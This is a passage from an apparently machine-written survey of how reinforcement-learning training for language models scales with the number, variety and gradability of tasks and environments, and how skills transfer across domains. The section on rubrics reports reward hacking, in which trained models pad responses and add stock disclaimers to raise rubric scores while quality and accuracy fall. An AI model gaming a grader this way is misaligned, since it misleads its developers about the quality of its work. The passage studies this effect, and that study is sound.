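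Qu and colleagues first tried to change the behaviour. They collected problems that the model almost never solved in as many as 128 attempts, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced successes on about 6% of them. Encouraging more varied output did no better and made the text increasingly random. Allowing larger updates after rare successes had much the same effect. Rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded did worse, since this method also needs a success to reward.

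They then mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time, hoping that skills would carry over. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on them alone. Adding even easier problems, which it solved about 60% of the time, reduced the number of hard problems solved further. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems where the model already earns rewards, and improving on those can hold it back on the others. In a small demonstration with one hard and one easy problem, choosing a closely related easy problem reduced the interference but didn't remove it.

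Hints did work. POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) gives the model the opening of a human-written solution to continue, so that some rollouts succeed. The model also trains on the same problems without the hint, and some of what it learns with the hint carries over. The share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts was about 13% higher than with the mixtures of hard and easy problems. On two maths competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the best results were 58% with one attempt and 83% with sixteen, compared with 48% and 77% before training.

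The hint doesn't have to come from a person. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes PrefixRL, which gives the current model the opening of an existing solution attempt it didn't write, and trains it to continue from that opening but not to reproduce it. In five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the opening grew longer, then jumped once it included a decisive step. The method therefore uses openings of several lengths.

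Sancaktar and colleagues instead changed the problems, using a stronger model to write a medium and an easy version of each of 1,012 hard programming problems. For example, one hard problem is to find the narrowest angle covering all the roads out of each place on a map, and its easy version is to find just the angle between two compass bearings. A control set had the same spread of difficulty but used unrelated problems. Training on the related versions helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but the difference on separate benchmarks was marginal.

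The order of problems made some difference. The conventional order, from easy to hard, led to fast learning but worse results on difficult test problems. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave a better balance, while starting with the hardest made the outcome depend heavily on lucky early successes. Training on medium problems alone did about as well as anything more elaborate. The hints in *POPE* therefore have the clearest measured benefit of these methods, though mainly for one 4-billion-parameter model in maths.

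### From small models to frontier training

These experiments use small models because laboratories can afford to run the experiments many times, and maths because answers are easy to check. Some of the findings should apply to models of any size, such as the lack of training signal when attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. Researchers can also use small models to test a remedy, such as more attempts per task, while keeping everything else the same.

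There is some evidence on how size changes the need for tasks. Tan and colleagues fitted the share of problems a model gets wrong, L, to the number of problems it has processed, D, with the formula

log L = −k log D + E

Here E is a constant for each model, and k measures how quickly the model learns. Larger models had a higher k, although the increase slowed above 32 billion parameters. With the fitted values for base models, doubling D cuts the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 3.5% and those of a 72-billion-parameter model by about 8%. A large model therefore learns more from each problem, but it may also exhaust a fixed set sooner. The early plateau of Qwen3-4B-Instruct is consistent with this, though that model already scored 94.7% on a standard maths benchmark before training, which left it little to learn from the easier tasks.

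These experiments don't establish the number of tasks at which a frontier model would saturate. ProRL's 136,000 tasks are mostly short problems, each with an answer or a set of tests, and a developer can afford two million attempts at one of them. Attempts at a software task that takes an agent several hours cost more, so a developer could not rely on groups of 512 in the same way. A long task also contains many separate decisions and may teach a model more than a maths problem does. Results from single-problem training are especially hard to extrapolate, because so much of the gain came from models learning to present their answers properly. Developers of frontier models fix problems with presentation early and cheaply, and they need to know how much further a model can improve after that.

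## Experiments on the number and variety of environments

Adding hundreds of thousands of new tasks got ProRL's stalled model improving again, but those tasks also covered new kinds of material, so the experiment doesn't show whether number or variety made the difference. Other researchers have tried to vary the two separately.

### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish trajectory scaling, which only adds rollouts of the same tasks, from task scaling, which adds new goals, constraints or starting states, and environment scaling, which adds new environments. They count an environment as new only if its rules differ: which actions the model can take, what those actions do, what the model observes afterwards, or what feedback it gets.

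Zhang and colleagues define the distance between two environments by comparing the sequences of observations, actions and feedback that result when the same agent acts in each. The distance is the largest difference that any agent in a given set produces. Two environments with different code can still have a distance of zero. In that case the two are indistinguishable to the model, and a developer who counts both is counting one environment twice.

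Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as environment scaling and what counts as task scaling. Zhang and colleagues class EnvScaler, which generates sets of tools, as environment scaling. They class InfiniteWeb, which generates websites, as task scaling because it checks only the parts of a site that particular tasks need. Li and colleagues put both under "scenario-level scaling", which adds tasks and scenarios within a shared type of environment.

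Zhang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need environment scaling. They accept that more tasks may be enough for a product whose interface rarely changes, and that careful human design is often the fastest way to get good environments. Their paper is a position paper, and measuring how much new rules add in practice requires training runs.

### RLVE's 400 environments

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 small environments by hand for RLVE. Each generates an unlimited number of problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku, or finding a route through a network that visits every point once. The model must work out the answer in text without running code, but the environment can run programs to check it. Checking can be much easier than solving. In the integration environment, a program generates a random function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the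 original from the derivative. The grader differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative the model was given, so the environment never has to solve an integral.

Each environment has a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, a list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, or 3 at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. The training program draws problems from a window of up to four levels and tracks the model's accuracy at the highest one. After at least 128 attempts at that level (eight groups of 16), it checks whether the model got 90% or more right. If so, it adds the next level and, once the window is full, drops the lowest. It then starts a new count. Even at a 90% pass rate, a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers 81% of the time.

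Zeng and colleagues tested adaptive difficulty against three fixed ranges of difficulty by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With a low maximum level, the model mastered every problem, so no usable problems remained. With levels 0 to 100, some problems always remained usable, but few had a suitable difficulty. By the formula above, a sorting problem at level 100 has a list of about 41,000 numbers, and the model could write only 8,192 tokens. Training on levels 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because the test problems came from the same range, but adaptive difficulty did about as well or better.

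A fixed difficulty range works even less well across many environments. When the researchers trained four models on 256 environments together, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all those levels but gave worse results for all four models. A developer with many varied environments can therefore lose much of their benefit by setting the wrong difficulty.

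### From 1 environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues then varied the number of environments. They set aside 50 of the 400 for testing and generated 50 problems from each. They trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments, with adaptive difficulty and otherwise identical settings. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication. The set of 4 added division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm, and the larger sets added graphs, geometry, counting and logic.

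Every increase in the number of environments improved accuracy on the held-out environments for all four models, including ProRL's saturated one. A shortage of problems in the smaller sets can't explain this, because even the single environment can keep producing harder ones. The models trained on more environments also had fewer training problems of each kind. At 128 problems per update, 400 updates use about 51,000 problems. With one environment, these are all multiplication problems, while with 256 environments there are about 200 of each kind. This is good evidence that variety helps when the amount of training and the method for setting difficulty stay the same.

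It is less clear how quickly the benefit diminishes. The paper plots the accuracies as curves and says only that each larger set did better. The steps are also unequal: the number of environments grows fourfold, fourfold again and then sixteenfold. If every fourfold increase added the same number of points, the last step would add twice as many points as the one before, but each new environment would contribute only a tenth as much, a steep decline for a developer who pays per environment.

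Some of the held-out environments closely resemble training environments, because Zeng and colleagues picked them at random from the same 400. One held-out task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and the training set of 256 includes an environment about counting such trees. One version of the number puzzle Countdown was used for training and another was held out. Training on larger sets may therefore give better results partly because they are more likely to contain something close to the test. Since the researchers tried only one set of each size, they can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of which ones were chosen.

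### New environments for a saturated model

In their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues tested on six benchmarks that were less similar to the training tasks, covering competition maths, programming and logic. They trained ProRL's saturated model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours, and its average score rose by 3.37 points. In a separate run, continued training on the original tasks added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. The gain per thousand GPU hours was therefore about 3.1 points with the new environments and 0.14 with the original tasks.

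The result nearly meets the test for a binding limit, because extra compute brought little improvement until the tasks changed. But the comparison doesn't count the work of writing 400 environments, which Zeng and colleagues describe as a substantial human effort. They tried using frontier models to write the environments, but found it hard to keep the prompts unambiguous, the problem generators reliable and the graders robust. The continued run also didn't make the best possible use of the old tasks, since NVIDIA got the same model to improve again with groups of 512.

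This experiment also does not separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty. RLVE introduced new kinds of problems and adjusted the difficulty of each kind to the model, while the ProRL tasks had fixed difficulty. The smaller experiments suggest that both mattered, because more environments helped when every run used adaptive difficulty, and adaptive difficulty helped when every run used the same 256 environments.

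In another comparison, Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from worked solutions but had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained it either on RLVE's 400 environments or on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult maths problems that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. After the same number of steps, the model trained with RLVE was about 2 points ahead on average. It led in programming, logic and two of the maths benchmarks, and did about equally well on the AIME competitions. Its lead in programming and logic is unsurprising, since DeepMath-103K contains only maths. Its AIME result is more impressive, since RLVE did not train it on competition maths.

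### One coding environment or four

Sancaktar and colleagues tested how best to use a fixed budget of 20,000 synthetic coding problems. They either put all of them in one environment or put 5,000 in each of four:

- In induction, the model writes a function to match examples of inputs and outputs.
- In deduction, it predicts a function's output for a given input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that produces a given output.
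- In fuzzing, it looks for a valid input that makes a test of the function fail.

Qwen3-8B Base improved more on two maths benchmarks when it trained on all four synthetic environments. It was slightly less likely to solve a coding problem in a single attempt, but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. The same pattern appeared when Sancaktar and colleagues compared the four environments with 25,000 real contest problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did better in maths after training on the four environments, and in coding when it had ten attempts.

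The one-environment and four-environment runs used the same number of problems, so extra data doesn't explain the difference. Difficulty might explain some of it. The synthetic induction problems were mostly easy, and training on them alone improved results on easy test problems but worsened results on medium ones. This didn't happen with four environments. Since Sancaktar and colleagues got good results elsewhere from medium problems alone, a single environment with a better spread of difficulty might have reduced the difference.

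The comparison with contest problems is harder to interpret because the source of the problems changed along with the number of environments. All four environments also use short programs. They involve different kinds of reasoning, but none requires the model to take a long series of actions in an unfamiliar application.

### Environments for tool use

*ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests variety in environments where a model acts through tools over many steps. The system generates tools and databases, tests the code, and maps how the tools depend on one another. It starts with a short chain of tool calls, then adds related records and distracting data until the agent can reach the goal by several routes. Agents trained in these environments improved on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, two tool-use benchmarks outside the training set. Tu and colleagues also varied the number of domains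 and conclude that greater diversity is essential for agents to generalise.

*Agent-World* (2026) gives results for 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest jumps between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500. Going from 500 to 1,978 brought smaller improvements. A rise from 7.0% to 47.0% on a web-search test would account for about half of the average gain, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on that test.

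*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, from a narrower comparison. Three Qwen3 models improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85, and they gained more in the first step. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first gain would be larger even if every environment were equally useful.

Curves like these isolate the effect of variety only if the number of tasks stays the same. The full *EnvFactory* set has 2,575 tasks, or about 30 per environment, so a random subset of its environments would normally have fewer tasks too.

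### Dividing a fixed number of tasks

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) kept the number of tasks fixed. They generated 64 simulated apps with over 10,000 functions in total, then trained 849 models on different selections of tasks. The models learned by imitating successful attempts by GLM-5.2, a stronger model, because running reinforcement learning for every selection would have been too expensive.

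With few tasks, it was better to concentrate on a few apps. For a 9-billion-parameter model, using 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, but using 64 apps was clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. The 8-app results also levelled off much lower. Even with 1,024 tasks per app, the median share of an app's functions in use was only 51%, so the results didn't level off because the model had practised everything the apps could do.

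Szot and colleagues fitted the results to the formula

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is the model's normalised score, A the number of apps, T the number of task instructions per app, S the number of starting databases per instruction, and D the amount of data in each database. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. The first factor sets a ceiling on the score, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. Adding only instructions can therefore bring the model closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. After fitting the formula to the smaller runs, the researchers predicted the scores of the largest ones with an average error of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula based only on the total number of tasks had an error of 0.171.

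In this formula, doubling the number of starting databases per instruction raises the ceiling as much as doubling the number of apps. This equivalence is partly an assumption, because Szot and colleagues gave A, S and D a shared coefficient. But they also tested databases separately and found that four per instruction worked best above 4,096 tasks. Zhang and colleagues would call adding databases task scaling, since only the starting state changes. A developer may therefore be able to get some of the benefits of variety without building new apps.

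Szot and colleagues then compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each. The other had 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction, and more distracting data. The scores below are percentage success rates on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, and on new apps made by the same generator.

| Model size | AppWorld, less varied set | AppWorld, more varied set | New apps, less varied set | New apps, more varied set |
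|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.4 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| 9 billion | 53.0 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| 27 billion | 73.8 | 74.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

On AppWorld, the benefit almost disappeared for the largest model. A longer run on the full dataset raised that model's score to 81.5%, so it still had room to improve. Larger models may need less variety to handle apps built by someone else, but a single comparison can't establish this. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the additional apps from that of the databases, which changed at the same time.

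In reinforcement learning, variety may become more useful than extra tasks at quite different budgets. Here, each task provided one successful example to imitate, regardless of how often the model being trained could solve it. In reinforcement learning, a task's value depends on the model's pass rate, and the model can learn from the same task repeatedly.

### Varying the harness

A developer can also create variety by changing the harness, the software through which a model receives instructions, uses tools and keeps track of its work. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made three versions of each of five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the form of the feedback, the handling of earlier messages, and the working procedure. These combine into 243 harnesses. One version of the tool set, for example, gives the tools meaningless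 names and adds others that do nothing.

Bai and colleagues distinguish this from environment scaling because the tasks and files stay the same. But under the definition Zhang and colleagues use, changing the tools or the feedback also changes the environment.

The researchers trained models for 300 steps on 13,500 workspace tasks. They chose one set of 3 harnesses that included every version of each part, and another of 18 that also included every pair of versions equally often. They tested the models with 18 unseen combinations of versions and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores below are the percentages Qwen3-4B-Instruct achieved on two benchmarks of general office and computer tasks.

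| Harnesses in training | ClawGym-Bench, unseen combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, unseen combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, chosen for coverage | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, chosen for coverage | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Three carefully chosen harnesses did at least as well as 18 random ones on three of the four measures. Training on all 243 harnesses worked less well than training on the 18 chosen ones, even though the full set included the combinations used in the test. One likely reason is that the budget was too small. With 16 tasks per step, each run had 4,800 groups of rollouts, which is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243. Szot and colleagues similarly found that fewer apps worked better when the task budget was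 small.

Repetition doesn't explain the improvement. Bai and colleagues normally used each task in two successive steps, with a different harness in each. Using the same harness for both steps gave mixed results, while changing the harness consistently did better. Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a confusing set of tools can make an easy task hard, but the underlying tasks were the same throughout.

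Training in varied harnesses mainly helped the model work in unfamiliar ones. A 30-billion-parameter model trained only in the original harness scored 59.8% on ClawGym-Bench in that harness, compared with 59.6% when trained in 18 harnesses. The varied training raised its score by 10.5 points in unseen combinations of harness parts and by 3.6 points in Claude Code. A developer can get this kind of robustness from existing tasks by writing 15 interchangeable parts, but on this evidence, doing so doesn't improve performance in a harness the model has already trained in.

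## Inventories: which kinds of work have automatically gradable tasks

Most of the experiments so far used maths, puzzles or code, where a program can easily check the result. Developers also want models to draft contracts, advise patients and run projects that last for weeks, but far fewer of those tasks have an automatic grader.

### What makes work gradable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

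According to Wei's "verifier's law", how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the results. He lists five properties that matter:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank many solutions to the same problem.

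Most benchmarks lack the last property because they only mark answers right or wrong, though Wei notes that averaging over many examples gives a finer score.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy asks whether a model can practise the work, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Wei's list doesn't include the first condition, which concerns the setting and rules out work such as winning an election. Karpathy writes that a model that can't practise has to rely on generalising from other training or on weaker methods such as imitation. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly said that imitation is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

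Developers can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a maths competition and a set of test cases for a program. Checking a repair to the leap-year function line by line is slow, but once someone has written good tests, a machine can check any number of repairs. Preparation helps less when the task is to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones.

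Neither essay measures the relationship, so "proportional" is a figure of speech here. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would have difficulty becoming popular. If so, researchers had few measurements of hard-to-check work for comparison, and the record of solved benchmarks can't show that models have made less progress on such work.

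### Open tasks by domain

The survey by Li and colleagues lists about 180 environments for agents, along with their sizes. Games account for 33 of them, more than any other domain, while code accounts for 20. Games already have rules and a way of winning, so their designers don't have to build much of the grader. None of the environments is specifically for law or creative writing.

The table below gives examples of open task sets. Most counts come from the survey. The count for SWE-rebench, a set of programming tasks from GitHub, comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), and the count for HealthBench, a set of medical prompts with rubrics, comes from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026).

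| Kind of work | What the grader checks | Examples of open task sets | What the grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Final answer against a reference | DeepMath-103K: about 103,000 | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Code | Whether tests pass | SWE-rebench: 21,336; SWE-bench: 2,294 | Poor design |
| Science questions | Chosen option or short answer | Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects): 2,500 | Lucky guesses; skill at running experiments |
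| Web search | Short answer against a known fact | BrowseComp: 1,266; GAIA: 466 | Whether the model used reliable sources |
| Office work | Final state of files and records, or a figure | EnterpriseOps-Gym: 1,150; OSWorld: 369 | Clarity; damage outside the checked records |
| Medicine | Output of code or a records query; rubric for advice | MedAgentGym: 13,238; HealthBench: 5,000 | Errors that no criterion covers |
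| Law | Rubric written by a lawyer | None in the survey | Weak arguments that still meet the criteria |
| Creative writing | Opinion of a model or a person | None in the survey | Originality, and readers' differing tastes |
| Long projects | Tests or measurements of the result; rubric for the parts | MLE-bench: 75; PaperBench: 20 | Whether others can maintain or build on the result |

These numbers are only a rough guide to supply. Researchers built most of the sets in the survey to test models, and a developer who trains on a test set can no longer use it as a test. Some of the largest sets can't be used for practice. One set for controlling Android phones has 715,142 items, but they are recordings of human demonstrations, so a model can't attempt the tasks itself and see the results. But Kourabi and Patel report that most companies selling environments keep them closed and supply them under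 exclusive contracts, so developers have more tasks than the open counts suggest.

The number of automatically gradable tasks varies widely between domains. *DAPO* used training batches of 512 maths problems. DeepMath-103K has enough problems for about 200 batches of that size without repeats, while OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, has too few for one.

Whether a task can be graded automatically depends as much on the form of the result as on the subject. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require a long search of the web but have a short answer. DeepResearch Bench and ReportBench, which require a written report on what the search found, have 100 tasks each. A grader can compare a name or a date with a reference, but a report is harder to grade because it can be good or bad in many ways.

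Code has a large supply of automatically gradable tasks partly because programmers already write tests for their own use, but most coding work still lacks a usable check. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336, or under 5%. Each change had to add or modify tests, including at least one that failed before the change and passed after it. Even with usable tests, one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

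Public collections of environments add to the supply, though partly by repackaging existing material. Prime Intellect, which runs an open hub for environments, offers bounties to people who build them. According to Barber and Denain, the bounties cover environments based on prominent benchmarks and textbook questions, as well as AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible.

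### Valuable work without a cheap check

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* to measure how well models do economically important work. They chose 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Kourabi and Patel give the examples of preparing a tax return for an invented person, making slides for a resort and cutting a commercial from stock footage. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

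OpenAI found no simple way to grade the results automatically. Instead, experts in each occupation compared and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, the researchers used 220 tasks, sampled each model three times per task, and had three experts grade each sample. Evaluating one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time.

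Grading by expert comparison would be too slow for training. A batch of 512 tasks with 16 rollouts each produces 8,192 results to grade. At one comparison per result, a single update to the model would require more than four years of full-time expert work.

The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so hiring more of them wouldn't produce a fully objective score. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the experts' judgements, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. That is close to the human figure, but choosing between two pieces of work at random would match the experts about half the time. The researchers offer the model as a cheaper proxy and still recommend human comparison.

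GDPval probably understates how much work lacks an automatic check. Its tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, so a model can at least start them. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks in 36 more occupations, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager. Its median task takes an expert 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and each task comes with a rubric.

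### Does gradable work improve first?

Wei and Karpathy both predict that models will improve fastest at work that is easy to check. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that require common sense and knowledge of a particular situation.

Results in maths fit the prediction. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers.

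But models also improved quickly at work that is hard to check automatically. In GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025), experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, according to Kourabi and Patel. Skills learned on gradable tasks may have carried over, or developers may have trained on the professional tasks with rubrics that they were already buying.

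More recent results are mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 69% on a benchmark of business workflows, up from Sol's 60%, but scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on the company's own version of GDPval. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point gap means Astra's work would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. The drop might mean that training on gradable work did little for open-ended work, or it might mean that Astra did less work on each task, since it took only 24 turns per task while Sol took 45. On a test of reasoning over professional documents, Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts, up from 27% for Sol.

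These results support the prediction only loosely. Scores reached 98% on a very hard maths benchmark and 31% on professional work, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of gradability.

Developers also choose which gradable work to train on. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes a later talk in which Karpathy said users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Dubach's example is the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to what the developer included in the training data. Chess was just as easy to grade before the jump, so gradability alone can't explain when models improved at it.

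### Extending the supply with rubrics

Rubrics are the main way of extending reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single right answer. In the usual scoring method, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model judges each criterion in the prompt's rubric separately, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. For a question about back pain, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for suggesting suitable exercise and 2 for avoiding jargon. A response that meets the first two criteria but uses jargon scores 0.8.

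Rubrics also let experts do their part of the checking in advance. GDPval's experts had to read every result, but an expert writes a rubric only once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of rollouts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's prompts, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still write most rubrics, and contracting firms such as Mercor supply them in large numbers, but some companies are trying to get models to write rubrics.

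Training on rubrics changes what models write. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues in which the model met 42.5% of "presence-based" criteria, up from 27.6%. These criteria reward a response for including something, such as a particular medical fact.

However, the responses got worse overall. Judges comparing responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, while the grader with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8%. Criteria that check whether a response includes something carried 90.2% of the weight, so the model could raise its score by writing more. Its responses became more complete but much less concise, and their factual accuracy fell. Some criteria rewarded advice to see a doctor, and the model could satisfy these with a stock disclaimer.

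A better grader doesn't fully solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a grader that wrongly marks a criterion as met from a rubric that leaves out something important. Stronger graders made far fewer mistakes of the first kind, but they still favoured worse responses whose flaws the rubric didn't mention. *Rubric Dropout* proposes scoring each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so that a response written to a template is less likely to score well. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add missing criteria. A count of prompts with rubrics therefore overstates the supply of good tasks unless someone has tested whether higher scores mean better work.

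### Missing checks and missing standards

Some work lacks a grader only because no one has built one. SWE-rebench excluded code changes that came without tests, but a programmer could write tests for many of them. Office tasks such as filing an expense report also have a clear correct result, which a developer can check by building a clone of the software and inspecting its records. A founder told Barber and Denain that such workflows would "explode" in 2026 because they are valuable and quantifiable.

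Even work that needs expert judgement usually has parts that a program could check. In GDPval, some models lost comparisons because they left out a promised file or used the wrong format. Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them by telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them. The same instructions reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. An automatic grader could also test for many of these faults, though a document with a clean layout can still contain bad advice.

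In other fields, a good check exists but is too expensive to use thousands of times. A biology experiment can show whether a prediction was right, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, and many take days. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, while 64 attempts at a coding task cost very little. Periodic Labs, a start-up, plans to test ideas in simulators before running the promising ones in its own laboratory. This would reduce the number of experiments, but each one would still take as long as the physical process requires.

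Creative and strategic work poses a different problem, because people may disagree about what counts as success. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* that scoring a model's individual steps works less well for creative writing than for coding. A developer can still train a model to satisfy one editor or group of readers, and may get a useful product. But a grader built from their preferences measures how well the model pleases them, and it may give low scores to work that other competent readers prefer.

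## Experiments on transfer from one domain to another

A large supply of maths tasks can make up for a shortage of contract-drafting tasks only if what a model learns from maths transfers well enough to contract drafting. To measure transfer, researchers train a model in one domain and test it in others.

### Training on maths alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems in two ways. One used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and the other used supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

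| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on all eight of the study's benchmarks outside maths, with gains ranging from under 1 point in following instructions to almost 55 in planning. The planning gain is doubtful evidence of transfer. Every trained model, including those that learned by imitation, scored between 65% and 70% on that test, so the untrained model was probably failing to give usable answers. Without that test, the gains outside maths are much smaller.

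Huan and colleagues also compared over 20 existing open models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept their other abilities better than those trained by imitation. Later experiments had similar results. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths after training it to find counterexamples. Before this training, the model already formatted its answers correctly and scored 83%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 88%, while supervised training alone left it at 82%. However, the solutions that models imitate in such comparisons often come from another model, so imitation may do worse partly because the text is unlike the model's own.

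Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether maths tasks are special. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems with an automatic answer check, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts, using a reward model (a second model trained on human preferences) to score the responses. Chat training did almost as well as maths training, with 79.2% against 79.8% on MATH500 and 82.3% against 82.9% on HumanEval. Maths training kept a small lead only on the hardest competition problems.

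Maths training improved conversation much less than chat training did. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended responses, maths training raised the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, and chat training raised it to 61.2%. Using more gradable questions didn't close the gap, as an existing model trained on 230,000 of them reached 30.3%. Because models supplied both the reward and the judgement, chat training may partly have taught the model to write responses that other models rate highly, though on a second benchmark its lead remained after the scoring discounted length and formatting. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in maths and code, while gains in conversation kept growing with more chat prompts.

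### Domains that need their own tasks

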